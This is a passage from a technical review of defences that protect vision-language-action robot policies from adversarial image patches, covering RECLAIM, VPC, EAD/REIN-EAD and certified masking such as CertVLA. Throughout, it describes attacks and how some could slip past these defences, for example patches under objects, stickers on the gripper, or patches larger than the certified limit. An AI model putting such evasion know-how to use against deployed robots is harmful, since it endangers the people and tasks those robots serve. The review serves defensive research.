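| Grey blending as the only edit | 37.5% | 32.0% |
| All proposed regions filled with grey, without comparing edits | 7.1% | 14.9% |
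| No temporal memory | 4.2% | 16.9% |

Attention alone is a poor guide to where the patch is. When RECLAIM filled every region that its attention map highlighted, the robot nearly always failed, probably because the filling also covered things the robot needed. RECLAIM separates the patch from useful objects mainly by trying the edits and comparing the policy's responses.

The version without memory made a full decision at every step, which took 4.5 times as many runs of the policy, and still did worst. Making a new decision each time apparently lets the mask jump around, so the patch keeps returning to view. An evaluation on single images would miss this failure. However, this version neither held an edit for 20 steps nor recalled earlier regions, so it is unclear which of the two the robot depends on. Holding an edit also suits this test because the camera and the patch's place in the image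 are fixed. On a wrist camera, the patch would move out from under the mask as the arm moves.

The choice among nine edits matters less. Inpainting alone came within 5 points of the full version, a difference that could be chance. Discounting the arm's position gained only 2.5 points on average. It seemed to help on Goal, where success fell from 65.0% to 53.3% without it, but each suite had only 60 rollouts, and the other three together showed no loss.

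### How model-agnostic is a filter that reads the policy?

Like PAD, RECLAIM leaves the policy frozen and needs no examples of patches. But PAD needs only the image, so it can run in front of a policy whose internals are inaccessible. RECLAIM needs the encoder's attention, the probabilities of the action tokens, the joint angles and a calibrated camera, as well as normal images to set its thresholds for each policy.

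These requirements exclude some current policies unless developers adapt the method. RECLAIM reads attention from a special summary token in the visual encoder, which not every encoder has. Its uncertainty measure requires discrete action tokens, but π0 and OpenVLA-OFT output continuous movements. For π0, developers could perhaps use the spread of several sampled movements instead, but they would have to show that it serves the same purpose. BYOVLA avoids both problems because it compares only finished actions, but it relies on outside models to identify what is irrelevant. *RECLAIM* does not test BYOVLA, so it is unknown which kind of feedback works better against patches.

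The geometry is also a practical burden. A simulator knows exactly where the arm and camera are, but on a real robot someone has to recalibrate the camera whenever it moves. Removing the arm discount had little effect on average, which suggests that RECLAIM might work without the geometry. However, the version without the discount still used the arm's position to reject unsuitable regions, so nobody has yet tested RECLAIM without any geometry.

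The only direct evidence on a second policy comes from NORA, another VLA with discrete action tokens. NORA succeeded in 61.3% of rollouts without a patch and 37.1% under UADA, and RECLAIM raised the latter to 40.1%. RECLAIM therefore recovered about 13% of the loss, compared with 77% on OpenVLA, and the 3-point gain could easily be due to chance. Some runs may also be missing, because no whole number of successes in 240 rollouts gives the exact reported figure of 40.12%. NORA almost never completes the Long tasks even without an attack, but excluding them changes little: on the other three suites, RECLAIM raised the success rate from 49.4% to 53.5%, compared with 80.0% without a patch.

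*RECLAIM* presents the NORA result as support for protecting different policies, but the result shows little more than that the method can run on a second one. NORA's attention may be less informative, or the attack may disturb it in a way that RECLAIM's attention scores do not capture. The researchers did not test PAD on NORA, so it is also unclear whether a filter that does not use the policy would have transferred any better.

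## Checking the image against the robot's joints and other views

RECLAIM uses the robot's joint angles only to avoid masking the real arm, but they can also reveal an attack. A patch on the table changes the camera image without changing the joint readings. The patch may also have less effect on a camera in a different position. A consistency check can therefore compare the image with the joint readings or with images from other positions.

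This idea is older than VLAs. *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (2017) describes a robot that predicts its next state from its own commands and compares the prediction with its sensor readings. The comparison is harder with a VLA because the encoder outputs embeddings rather than positions, so a defence first has to decode the arm's position from the embeddings.

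### Measuring the mismatch

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* presents a way to do this called visual-proprioceptive consistency (VPC). It relies on the finding, described earlier, that patches which work across tasks distort how the encoder represents the robot's arm.

VPC first calculates where the arm should appear in the image. It samples points on the surface of the manufacturer's 3D model of the wrist, palm and gripper, and uses the joint angles to find each point's position in space. It then uses the camera's calibration (its position, direction and lens properties) to find the pixel where each point should be. Every image square that contains at least one of these points belongs to the expected arm region.

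The next step is to find the squares whose embeddings look like the arm. From clean training frames, VPC learns the mean *μ* and covariance *Σ* of the embeddings in the arm region. The distance of an embedding *z* from a typical arm embedding is

(*z* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*),

which gives less weight to differences that are common among arm embeddings. VPC calculates the distance from a typical background embedding in the same way and subtracts the arm distance from it. The result is high for squares that resemble the arm more than the background. A softmax function converts these results into weights *q*ᵢ that add up to 1.

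The mismatch score is

*D* = √(Σᵢ *q*ᵢ *d*ᵢ²),

where *d*ᵢ is the distance from square *i* to the nearest square of the expected arm region. Squares inside the region have *d*ᵢ = 0 and add nothing.

For example, the arm might be expected to fill the top two squares of the left column in a 4-by-4 grid. In a clean image, these two squares might hold 95% of the weight and a square next to them the other 5%. Then *D* = √(0.05 × 1²) ≈ 0.22. If a patch in the bottom right corner takes 25% of the total weight from the arm, the nearest arm square is three columns and two rows away, so *d*² = 3² + 2² = 13, and *D* = √(0.05 × 1 + 0.25 × 13) ≈ 1.8.

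The score can also rise when the patch doesn't look like an arm. The weights add up to 1, so an attack that makes the real arm less recognizable shifts weight to other parts of the image.

### Masking the squares responsible

When *D* exceeds a threshold, VPC looks for the squares that caused the mismatch. It calculates how strongly each pixel affects *D*, averaging over 16 noisy copies of the image to get a steadier estimate. The real arm affects *D* strongly too, so VPC excludes the expected arm region and ranks the remaining squares. It masks the highest-ranked square, recalculates *D* and continues until *D* falls below the threshold or the number of masked squares reaches a limit.

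Masking stops the other squares from attending to the masked one in every layer of the visual encoder, so the patch can no longer spread its effect through attention. VPC leaves the pixels unchanged, so it does not risk inventing details, but the encoder loses useful information from the masked squares. A low *D* after masking shows only that the arm appears where it should, and the encoder may still misrepresent the bowl.

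### Results in simulation and on a real arm

The study measures detection with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked frame scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Each LIBERO suite contributed 280 clean frames and 280 attacked frames per attack. The table gives the mean AUROC over the four suites and the average success rate without and with VPC, from 100 rollouts per suite.

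| Attack | OpenVLA, AUROC | OpenVLA, success rate | π0, AUROC | π0, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 68% → 68% | | 92% → 92% |
| UADA | 0.998 | 0% → 64% | Not tested | Not tested |
| UPA | 0.990 | 5% → 62% | Not tested | Not tested |
| TMA | 0.998 | 0% → 65% | Not tested | Not tested |
| EDPA | 0.995 | 0% → 62% | 0.998 | 82% → 92% |
| UPA-RFAS | 0.999 | 0% → 63% | 0.986 | 76% → 92% |
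| VLA-Hijack | 0.992 | 2% → 62% | 0.998 | 21% → 89% |
| Second robot arm | 0.974 | 4% → 60% | 0.950 | 45% → 83% |

The mean AUROC was at least 0.95 for every attack, and VPC restored most of the lost success. Under UADA, VPC raised OpenVLA's success rate from 0% on every suite to 69% on Spatial, 75% on Object, 68% on Goal and 45% on Long. RECLAIM averaged 53% under UADA, with a similar success rate before the attack, but the two experiments used different patches and placements.

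The last row, the phantom-robot test with the unoptimized second arm described earlier, shows most clearly what the joint readings add. Other detectors can find optimized patches because the patches are unusual. Deep kNN, which compares a frame's features with those of stored clean frames, had a mean AUROC of 0.94 to 0.99 for the patches on OpenVLA and did slightly better than VPC on π0. With the second arm, its AUROC fell to 0.78 on OpenVLA and 0.71 on π0, and Jedi, which looks for high entropy, did no better than guessing. The second arm looks normal, so only the joint angles can show which arm is real. For the same reason, VPC might raise an alarm when another robot works in view of the camera, unless the expected region includes that robot too.

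VPC needs a fixed threshold when deployed. The researchers chose one without attack examples, by adding random noise patches to clean frames and keeping false alarms on them below 5%. With this threshold, VPC detected 97.8% of attacked frames on OpenVLA and 93.8% on π0, with false alarms on 1.7% and 0.9% of clean frames. At a rate of 1.7%, a 220-step rollout would have almost four false alarms, so a robot that stopped at every alarm would be hard to use. VPC instead masks a few squares and continues, and the clean success rates suggest this does little harm.

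The reported success rates may be slightly too high, because they may leave out attacks that the detector missed. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models* describes the simulated rollouts as having "adversarial attacks detected by our VPC detector", which could also mean only that the detector was running. Even if missed attacks were left out, the effect on OpenVLA would probably be small. On Long, where detection was weakest, VPC found 91.8% of attacked frames. If it missed the same share of whole rollouts and every missed attack caused a failure, the success rate under UADA would be 41% instead of 45%. The drop would probably be smaller than that, because the detector has many chances to detect the patch during a rollout.

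The test on a real arm does not have this ambiguity. In the toy-duck task, the UPA patch had cut OpenVLA's successes from 19 to 5 out of 20. VPC detected the attack in all 20 defended trials, and the robot completed 16 of them. The improvement from 5 to 16 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the test covered only one task and one kind of patch. The study gives no false-alarm rate for the real robot.

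### Attacks on objects

According to the study, VPC cannot detect an attack that changes how the policy perceives an object but not how it perceives the arm. The study also suggests that such attacks may transfer poorly, because the attacker may need detailed knowledge of the tasks and objects.

More recent results make that less reassuring. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) placed a flat patch, 25 cm square, under an object the robot had to handle. They optimized two versions on one policy and tested them on four others in LIBERO. π0's average success rate fell from 93% to about 25%, compared with 76% for a random pattern of the same size. OpenVLA-OFT's fell from 96% to about 50%, compared with 88% for the random pattern. The attacker needed to know which object mattered in the task, but nothing about the internals of these four policies.

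In tasks with two objects to move, Liu and colleagues put the patch under the second. Across five policies, the robots completed only 2% to 3% of rollouts, but in 87% to 90% of the failures they had already handled the first object correctly. To do that, they must have located their own arms well enough. The patch therefore seems to disrupt how the robot handles the object above it more than how it perceives its arm. It may also disrupt perception of the arm only once the gripper comes close. Nobody has tested VPC against this patch, so it is unknown whether *D* would rise.

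The check may also miss a sticker on the gripper, because any weight the sticker attracts lies inside the expected arm region, where *d*ᵢ is zero. In tests with patches at 50 positions, the AUROC was at least 0.90 even when the patch was only one or two squares from the arm, but the reported distances don't include patches on the arm.

### Trusted joints and a calibrated camera

A mismatch between the image and the joint readings does not show which is wrong. VPC treats the joint readings as correct, so it could wrongly flag the image if an attacker falsified them. *ViSTR-GP* (Aftabi, Samaha and colleagues, 2025) treats the camera as correct instead. It estimates the joint angles from an overhead camera that the robot's controller cannot influence, and compares them with the reported angles. On a real robot, it detected replayed joint readings that hid deviations of less than a centimetre.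 The same comparison can therefore detect a false image or false joint readings, depending on which source the engineers have secured.

Joint readings can also be wrong without an attack. According to *Real-time Perception meets Reactive Motion Generation* (2017), measured joint angles and models of the arm's geometry are often inaccurate on real robots, which causes errors in the calculated hand position. VPC can tolerate small errors because its grid is coarse. If the image is 16 squares wide and shows a metre of table, each square covers about 6 cm.

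A displaced camera is a bigger problem. When the researchers rotated the simulated camera by 5° but kept the old calibration, *D* separated the shifted frames from normal ones with an AUROC of about 0.95. Engineers could use *D* to detect a knocked camera. But VPC would treat the shift as an adversarial patch and mask parts of the image, when the right response is to recalibrate the camera.

Changes in lighting and background had less effect. The AUROC stayed above 0.90 on every suite without any new setup. However, the AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it would stay high even if new lighting raised the scores of clean and attacked frames alike. In that case the old threshold would cause many more false alarms.

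VPC is model-agnostic and leaves the policy frozen, but it needs the encoder's embeddings, the ability to trace their effect back to the pixels, and control over the encoder's attention. It therefore cannot protect a policy that returns only actions. Unlike RECLAIM, it doesn't use the probabilities of action tokens, so it also works on π0. An attacker who knows about VPC can try to keep *D* low, although this weakened the attack in the study's own test.

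### Moving the camera to get more evidence

Additional views can provide evidence when joint readings are irrelevant, such as when identifying a face. *Embodied Active Defense* (EAD) (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adds two networks to a recognition model with a frozen visual backbone. The perception network combines the current image with a summary of earlier ones to produce an answer and an updated summary. The movement network uses the summary to choose how to turn the camera. In the main experiments, this cycle runs for four steps.

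The two networks learn together. Wu and colleagues show that, under ideal conditions, this training teaches the movement network to choose the next view that most reduces uncertainty about the answer. The training images contain patches of random noise instead of optimized attacks, so EAD isn't tailored to a particular attack. But the training needs a differentiable simulator, which calculates how a small turn of the camera changes each pixel.

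The main test was face recognition. Attackers wore patterned glasses that covered 8% of the image and tried either to pass as another person or to avoid recognition. Without a defence, four kinds of attack succeeded in 89% to 100% of cases. With EAD, impersonation succeeded in 3% to 7% of cases and avoiding recognition in 0% to 14%. Accuracy without an attack rose from 88.9% to 90.5%.

Wu and colleagues also tested how much each part of EAD contributed. The most informative comparison used 3DAdv, an attack that optimizes the glasses for viewing angles up to 15° to either side.

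| Method | Impersonations that succeeded under 3DAdv |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, several random views | 77% |
| EAD's perception network, random views | 31% |
| Perception and movement networks | 11% |
| Both networks, trained with noise patches | 7% |

Using several views is therefore not enough if the attacker has prepared for them. Most of the improvement came from learning how to combine the views, and choosing them well helped further. Against the three other attacks, random views with the ordinary model were enough to cut the attackers' success rate to between 4% and 8%.

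EAD was less effective in street scenes from the driving simulator CARLA, where patches on billboards interfered with an object detector. The attacks lowered the detector's average precision from 46.6% to between 31% and 34%, and EAD raised it back to about 39%.

### REIN-EAD

EAD chooses each view for its immediate benefit and often returns to angles it has already seen. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (REIN-EAD; Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the movement network by trial and error (reinforcement learning). This works with ordinary simulators and allows 16 steps instead of four.

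After each new view, the movement network receives the reward

*r*ₜ = *L*ₜ₋₁ − 0.95 *L*ₜ,

where *L*ₜ is the error of the answer after view *t*. If the error falls from 2.0 to 1.0, the reward is 1.05. If it stays at 2.0, the reward is only 0.1. When later rewards are discounted by the same factor, the intermediate errors cancel out, and the total depends only on the first and last errors. The camera can therefore accept an uninformative view that leads to a better one.

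On faces, REIN-EAD performed about as well as EAD against attacks that did not take the defence into account. Its main advantage is that it can be trained for other tasks. Yang and colleagues tested it on 3D scans of objects from 176 categories, with patches covering 20% of the object's bounding box. Attacks with full access to the classifier succeeded at least 94% of the time without a defence and 3% to 4% of the time with REIN-EAD.

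REIN-EAD also protected a vehicle detector in CARLA. The detector's average precision was 81% without a patch and 28% to 39% with one and no defence. REIN-EAD kept it at 82% to 83% under all four attacks. One attack used a camouflage pattern made from colours in the surroundings. PatchZero, a filter trained to find and remove patches, reached only 41% against this pattern, compared with 75% to 76% against the other three. REIN-EAD reached 83% because it does not have to recognize the patch.

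Some of this protection may come from moving the camera to where the patch is hard to see. In the face tests, Yang and colleagues limited the camera to about 20° sideways and 14° up or down, so it could not find an angle that hid the glasses. With the scanned objects, it could move 90° to either side, where a flat patch on the front would be almost invisible. A robot that can walk around an object has the same advantage, unless the pattern covers every side. REIN-EAD also failed when the patch hid an essential feature. For example, it kept classifying a green doll as broccoli when the patch covered the doll's face.

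### Why recognition is an easier case than manipulation

The survey *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (2025) lists EAD among the defences for robots that navigate. But the tests of EAD and REIN-EAD covered recognition in simulation and did not require a robot to complete a task.

Moving the camera as a defence could itself cause a manipulation policy to fail. A face recognition system can combine many views into one answer because a face belongs to the same person from every angle. A manipulation policy has to turn each image into a movement, and it often learned to do this from one camera position. OpenVLA keeps no earlier images to combine. In *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation* (2026), the success rates of 49 manipulation policies fell by an average of 33 percentage points when the target first appeared 10 cm out of place in the wrist camera's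 view.

Collecting more views is also difficult in practice. A camera fixed above a table cannot move, and a wrist camera moves only when the gripper does, so the robot would have to interrupt its grasp. Meanwhile, the object it was holding or pushing might move. Combining EAD with VPC would also require the camera's exact position for every image. EAD is a better fit for a robot with a separate object detector, which could view a cup from several sides before the planner starts, but nobody has yet tested it this way.

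A second fixed camera avoids most of these obstacles, but an attacker can prepare for it. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) optimizes a 3D object to mislead policies with wrist cameras. The object attracts the robot towards itself, which also keeps it in the camera's view. The patch by Liu and colleagues worked when the policy used a fixed and a wrist camera together. The patch physically lies on the table, so both cameras show it in the correct place and a check of the scene's geometry would miss it. To detect it, a defence would have to compare what the policy infers from each view, such as the position of the bowl.

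## Guarantees from masking every possible patch position

Researchers have tested the defences described so far only against particular patches, and an attacker may find a better one. A certificate removes this uncertainty with a proof that covers every patch up to a stated size, whatever its pattern and however much the attacker knows about the defence. The certificates discussed here rely on the fact that if a defence masks every possible patch position, one of the masks must hide the patch.

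### PatchCleanser's two rounds of masks

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) applies this idea to image classifiers. It places a plain square mask on the image, runs the classifier, and repeats this for a fixed set of positions. Suppose a photograph shows a dog, and a patch makes the classifier output "cat". When the mask hides the patch, the classifier outputs "dog", but most mask positions leave the patch visible and the output is still "cat", so a majority vote would give the wrong label.

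A second round of masking settles the disagreement. For each mask that produced a minority label, the defence keeps that mask in place and adds each mask in the set in turn. If every doubly masked image gets the same minority label, the defence returns that label. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label. On a clean image, all the first-round masks usually produce the same label, so the second round is unnecessary.

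The guarantee holds for an image if the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every pair of masks. There are two cases to check:

- A first mask that hides the patch gives the right label, and so does every second mask added to it. If this label is in the minority, the defence accepts it.
- A first mask that leaves the patch visible may give a wrong label. But one of the second masks then hides the patch and gives the right label, so the results disagree and the defence rejects the wrong one.

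The first round cannot agree on a wrong label either, because one of its masks hides the patch.

On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same classifier without a defence. For 62.1% of the images, the guarantee held against any square patch covering 2% of the image. This is a lower bound on accuracy under such attacks. In a smaller test on 1,000 images, accuracy was 77.2% under one attack and 69.9% under a stronger one that tried more positions and ran for longer. Another attack could lower it further, but not below the 63.6% certified for those 1,000 images.

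### The covering rule

The masks must leave no gap that a patch could fit into. Let *P* be the side of the largest patch, *M* the side of a mask and *s* the stride, which is the distance from one mask to the next. Xiang and colleagues prove that the masks cover every position if

*P* ≤ *M* − *s* + 1.

With *M* = 75 and *s* = 38, the first mask along a row of pixels covers pixels 0 to 74 and the second covers 38 to 112. A 38-pixel patch that starts at pixel 37 ends at pixel 74, so the first mask covers it. If it starts at pixel 38, the second mask covers it. A 39-pixel patch that starts at pixel 37 ends at pixel 75, so it extends beyond the first mask and starts before the second. The limit is therefore 38 pixels, which matches the rule (75 − 38 + 1 = 38).

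In an image 224 pixels wide, masks starting at pixels 0, 38, 76, 114 and 149 are enough. The last step is shorter so that the mask ends at the edge of the image. The same five positions apply vertically, which makes 5 × 5 = 25 masks, each hiding 11% of the image. Smaller masks would hide less of what the policy needs, but more of them would be needed.

### From labels to movements

A policy rarely predicts exactly the same action when different parts of an image are masked. If a mask hides a corner of the table, the policy may move the gripper a millimetre further left, which usually doesn't matter. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser from one label per image to several, but it still compares discrete labels. CertVLA, which Lu and colleagues published in August 2026, instead checks whether the predicted actions are close enough to each other.

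With a first mask *i* on the image, the policy predicts an action *A*ᵢ, called the anchor. With a second mask *j* added, it predicts *A*ᵢⱼ. The distance *d*(*A*ᵢⱼ, *A*ᵢ) is the average difference over all action components and all movements the robot will make before its next decision. Before averaging, the formula divides each difference by the gap between the anchor's value and the farther end of that component's range. For a range from −1 to 1 and an anchor value of 0, the divisor is 1, so a difference of 0.05 counts as 0.05.

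Some pairs of masks hide more important parts of the scene than others and change the action more, even without an attack. CertVLA measures this on a set of clean rollouts. For each pair, *Q*ᵢⱼ is the 95th percentile of the distances in those rollouts, and the normalized difference is

*z*ᵢⱼ = *d*(*A*ᵢⱼ, *A*ᵢ) / (*Q*ᵢⱼ + ε),

where the tiny number ε prevents division by zero. If *Q*ᵢⱼ is 0.02, a distance of 0.05 gives *z*ᵢⱼ = 2.5.

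A second set of clean rollouts determines the tolerance τ. Each rollout gets the score

*S* = max over decisions of (min over *i* of (max over *j* of *z*ᵢⱼ)).

For each first mask, CertVLA finds the largest difference that any second mask causes, then keeps the smallest of these values. It repeats this for every decision in the rollout, and *S* is the largest result. *S* is therefore the smallest tolerance at which every decision would have had an acceptable action. Lu and colleagues use the scores from the calibration rollouts to choose τ so that a new clean rollout passes with a probability of at least 1 − α. They set α to 0.5, which makes τ the median score.

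When the robot is running, CertVLA tries the first masks in order and executes the first anchor that changes by at most τ, whichever second mask is added. The table shows an invented example with three masks, a tolerance τ of 1.5 and a patch that only the right-hand mask hides.

| First mask | *z* with left mask | *z* with middle mask | *z* with right mask | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 0.9 | 5.0 | Rejected |
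| Middle | 0.8 | 0 | 4.2 | Rejected |
| Right | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0 | Accepted |

With the left or middle mask, the patch still influences the anchor, so the action changes abruptly when the right-hand mask hides the patch. Adding the other masks has little effect on the action if the right-hand mask is already in place.

If no anchor passes, CertVLA executes the one with the lowest recorded score and marks the decision as uncertified. This fallback may be a bad action. To save time, the program stops checking a first mask as soon as one second mask exceeds the tolerance, so the recorded score can exclude much larger differences from the remaining second masks.

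### Why an accepted action is close to a clean one

The central result follows in four steps:

1. The patch is no larger than *P*, so at least one mask in the set hides it completely. Call this mask *j*\*.
2. Put any first mask *i* on the attacked image and then add *j*\*. The patch's pixels now have the mask's fixed colour, and all other pixels are the same as in the clean image with the same two masks. The two images are identical.
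3. The policy therefore predicts the same action for both. So *A*ᵢⱼ\*, although computed from the attacked image, is a prediction that the patch has not influenced.
4. CertVLA accepts the anchor *A*ᵢ only if it is close to *A*ᵢⱼ for every *j*, and *j*\* is one of them.

The executed action therefore satisfies

*d*(*A*ᵢⱼ\*, *A*ᵢ) ≤ τ(*Q*ᵢⱼ\* + ε).

The proof holds without anyone knowing which mask is *j*\*. It also doesn't depend on the patch's appearance, which is an advantage over filters that look for unusual pixels. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to make patches that look like ordinary pictures, and needs no access to the policy beyond its predicted actions. In simulation, these patches cut OpenVLA's average success rate to 14.0%, compared with 60.5% for unoptimized ordinary pictures. CertVLA's proof covers such patches just as it covers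 any others of the same size.

The second step works only because the masks have a fixed colour. Filling the masked area from its surroundings (inpainting) could copy traces of the patch into that area. The third step requires the policy to give the same output for the same image. π0 starts from random numbers, so the comparison has to use the same random numbers each time.

An accepted anchor may still come from an image in which the patch is visible, if the patch has little effect on the action. The bound holds in that case too.

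CertVLA extends the result to a whole rollout by repeating the check at every decision, and certifies the rollout only if every check passes. The patch may move from one image to the next, as long as it stays within the size limit.

### Closeness does not guarantee success

A rollout is certified if every executed action was close to some action the policy would have predicted with the patch erased. Lu and colleagues state that this does not by itself guarantee that the robot completes the task.

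One reason is that the clean prediction comes from an image with two masks, which can together hide up to 22% of the scene. If the masks hide the cup as well as the patch, the policy may predict a poor movement, and the certificate then guarantees only that the output is close to that poor movement. This is especially likely when the attack is a texture on the object the robot has to pick up, because any mask that hides the texture also hides the object.

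The tolerance also depends on the policy. If a policy's actions vary a lot when parts of the image are masked, its *Q* values are large and CertVLA accepts larger differences, so a certificate for that policy guarantees less. Even small differences can matter. For an anchor in the middle of its range, the noise that made π0 fail almost half the time in tests by Guo and colleagues corresponds to a distance of only 0.05.

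Finally, each comparison starts from the position the robot has reached. If one certified action moves the gripper slightly off course, the next comparison starts from there, so the proof does not limit how far the robot can drift from the path it would have taken without the patch.

*Beyond Patch Removal* shows that errors of the same size can have very different consequences. In its experiment, an EDPA patch disturbed OpenVLA-OFT for five chunks of movements on LIBERO's Long suite and was then removed. The robot completed 36.2% of these rollouts, compared with 89.9% after random errors of the same size and 87.0% when the random errors kept pointing in one direction. The patch's errors did not have to stay within CertVLA's tolerance, so this is not a direct test of the certificate. But it suggests that an attacker who can choose the direction of small errors may do much more damage than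 random errors would.

Lu and colleagues add an assumption, called dual-mask rollout correctness, that every rollout whose actions all stay close to patch-erased predictions ends in success. Under this assumption, a certified rollout must succeed, but the assumption takes for granted most of what a user would want to know. Engineers cannot confirm it by testing because it covers every possible sequence of small deviations.

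### Two meanings of "certified"

The certified percentages for PatchCleanser and CertVLA measure different things. For PatchCleanser, Xiang and colleagues count the clean, labelled images on which no patch within the limit can succeed, so their 62.1% also covers future attacks that stay within that limit. Lu and colleagues test CertVLA by running the robot under particular attacks, and they count the successful rollouts in which every decision passed the check. A different patch could lower that percentage by making more decisions fail the check. The proof guarantees the closeness property only for the rollouts that still pass.

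However, CertVLA can issue its certificate while the robot is running, on an image that may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains why PatchCleanser's check cannot do this. A user who doesn't know the true label could check whether all doubly masked images give the same label as the unmasked image. But if a patch has changed the label of an otherwise certifiable image, the mask that hides the patch changes it back, so the labels disagree and the check fails.

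MRCert solves this for classifiers by applying up to four masks at once. It can certify that the returned label is the one the clean image would have had, which is a stronger guarantee than closeness to some masked prediction. However, it certifies a smaller share of images. MRCert certified 35.1% of patched ImageNet images when the patches were 16 by 16 pixels, less than a fifth of the area that CertVLA allows.

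### Results by policy

Lu and colleagues tested four policies on LIBERO, with patches from two earlier attack methods and with object textures from Tex3D. "Defended" is the success rate with CertVLA running, and "certified" counts only the successes in which every decision passed. The figures are averages over the four suites.

| Policy | Patches, defended | Patches, certified | Textures, defended | Textures, certified |
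|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned for masking | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.75% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.75% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

Under patches, every successful OpenVLA-OFT rollout was certified. The gap between success and certification was widest for π0, mainly because of the Spatial suite, where 82% of rollouts succeeded but only 36% were certified. A rollout loses its certificate if even one decision falls outside the tolerance, so it can succeed without being certified. Textures were hardest to defend against on the Long suite, where OpenVLA-OFT's defended success rate was 40%, compared with 86% under patches.

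The benefit of CertVLA is hard to judge from the table of results, which gives no success rates without an attack or without the defence. Kim and colleagues measured a clean average of 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, so 94% under attack is a good result. For OpenVLA, they measured 76.5%, well below the 94% that the defended version achieved under attack. The defence cannot explain this difference, since removing a patch should at best restore the clean success rate. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA on masked images before the test, and this training probably made it better at the tasks.

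The fine-tuning also weakens the claim that CertVLA is model-agnostic. CertVLA can run on a frozen policy and needs only the policy's predicted actions, which is less access than RECLAIM or VPC requires. But a policy that performs poorly on masked images may need retraining before the defence is useful. In image classification, training with masks raised the certified accuracy of one PatchCleanser model from 39.4% to 78.8% on the small images of CIFAR-10.

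With α = 0.5, CertVLA guarantees certificates for only half of clean rollouts. A robot that stopped at every uncertified decision might therefore fail to finish half its tasks even without an attacker. A smaller α would certify more rollouts but also raise the tolerance, so each certificate would guarantee less.

The tolerance is the median score of the calibration rollouts, so about half of similar rollouts should be certified, but OpenVLA-OFT was certified in at least 94% of the attacked rollouts. Unless the calibration set was very small or many scores were tied, the test rollouts must have had systematically lower scores than the calibration rollouts. This difference needs an explanation because the guarantee assumes that the two groups are alike.

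The only physical test used π0.5 on one arm of a two-armed robot, with one external and one wrist camera. In ten trials of a pick-and-place task per condition, the results were:

| Condition | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| No patch | 90% |
| Patch, no defence | 40% |
| Patch, CertVLA | 60% |
| Patch, CertVLA, certified | 30% |

The robot succeeded in six of ten trials with CertVLA, two more than without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Three of the six successes were certified. The trials show that the method can run on a real robot, but give little evidence of how well it protects one.

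### Larger patches and second cameras

In their analysis of the settings, Lu and colleagues use a patch limit of 38 pixels and masks of 75 pixels, as in the 25-mask example above. A 38-pixel square covers 2.9% of a 224-pixel image. Xu and colleagues and Pang and colleagues used patches that cover about 5%, roughly 50 by 50 pixels, so a proof with a 38-pixel limit does not apply to those patches.

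Patches within this limit can still be harmful, since Yin and Zhang's attack made undefended OpenVLA fail most of the time with a patch covering 2% of the image. But larger patches do more damage, as the UPA-RFAS results showed, and the attacks used to test CertVLA had to stay within its limit. CertVLA's defended success rates are therefore not directly comparable with those of defences tested on 5% patches.

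Engineers can raise the patch limit to 50 pixels in two ways. If they keep 25 masks, each mask must be 84 pixels wide and hides 14% of the image instead of 11%. If they keep the 75-pixel masks, the stride falls to 26 and they need 49 masks. In tests, Lu and colleagues found that both defended and certified success fell when they raised the patch limit with the mask size fixed, and also when they made the masks larger.

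An attacker can also use a patch larger than the limit the engineers set. If the image shows one metre of table, a 38-pixel limit corresponds to about 17 cm, and the 25 cm patch from *One Patch, Many Policies* would be about 56 pixels wide. On a wrist camera, a patch takes up more of the image as the gripper approaches. A sticker 20 pixels wide at first is 60 pixels wide when the camera is three times closer. CertVLA does not measure the patch, so it could still issue a certificate in these cases, but the proof would no longer apply.

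The proof also covers only one bounded region in each camera view, so it doesn't apply to two small stickers far apart, even if their total area is tiny. Xiang and colleagues show how to handle two patches by using every combination of two masks instead of single masks. On a sample of ImageNet images, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy was 63.2% for one patch covering 2% of the image and 45.8% for two patches covering 1% each.

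Policies with two cameras raise a similar difficulty. A patch on the table usually appears at different positions in the external and wrist images, and step 2 of the proof requires one combined mask that hides it in both. If each view has 25 possible mask positions, covering every combination takes 25 × 25 = 625 masks. 25 masks are enough only if the patch is visible in only one view or if its position in one image determines its position in the other.

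### Counting the policy calls

Each masked image requires another run of the policy. CertVLA first runs the policy on the unmasked image to get a fallback action. For each first mask it checks, it needs one run for the anchor and up to 25 for the second masks. If the first anchor passes, the total is 1 + 1 + 25 = 27 runs, which would take OpenVLA several seconds if it processed the images one after another. If all 25 first masks need a full check, the total is 1 + 25 × 26 = 651 runs.

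A patch increases the number of runs because CertVLA has to reject first masks that leave the patch visible until it finds one that passes. Early stopping limits this increase. If every first mask failed at its first check, the total would be only 51 runs. The number of masks has a larger effect. A 50-pixel patch requires 49 masks, which take between 51 runs, when the first anchor passes, and 2,451 in the worst case.

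Some of these runs are redundant. If all masks have the same colour, masking the left side and then the right gives the same image as the reverse order. A program that stored its results would need at most 326 runs for 25 masks instead of 651. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also predict several movements at a time, so they don't need these runs for every movement.

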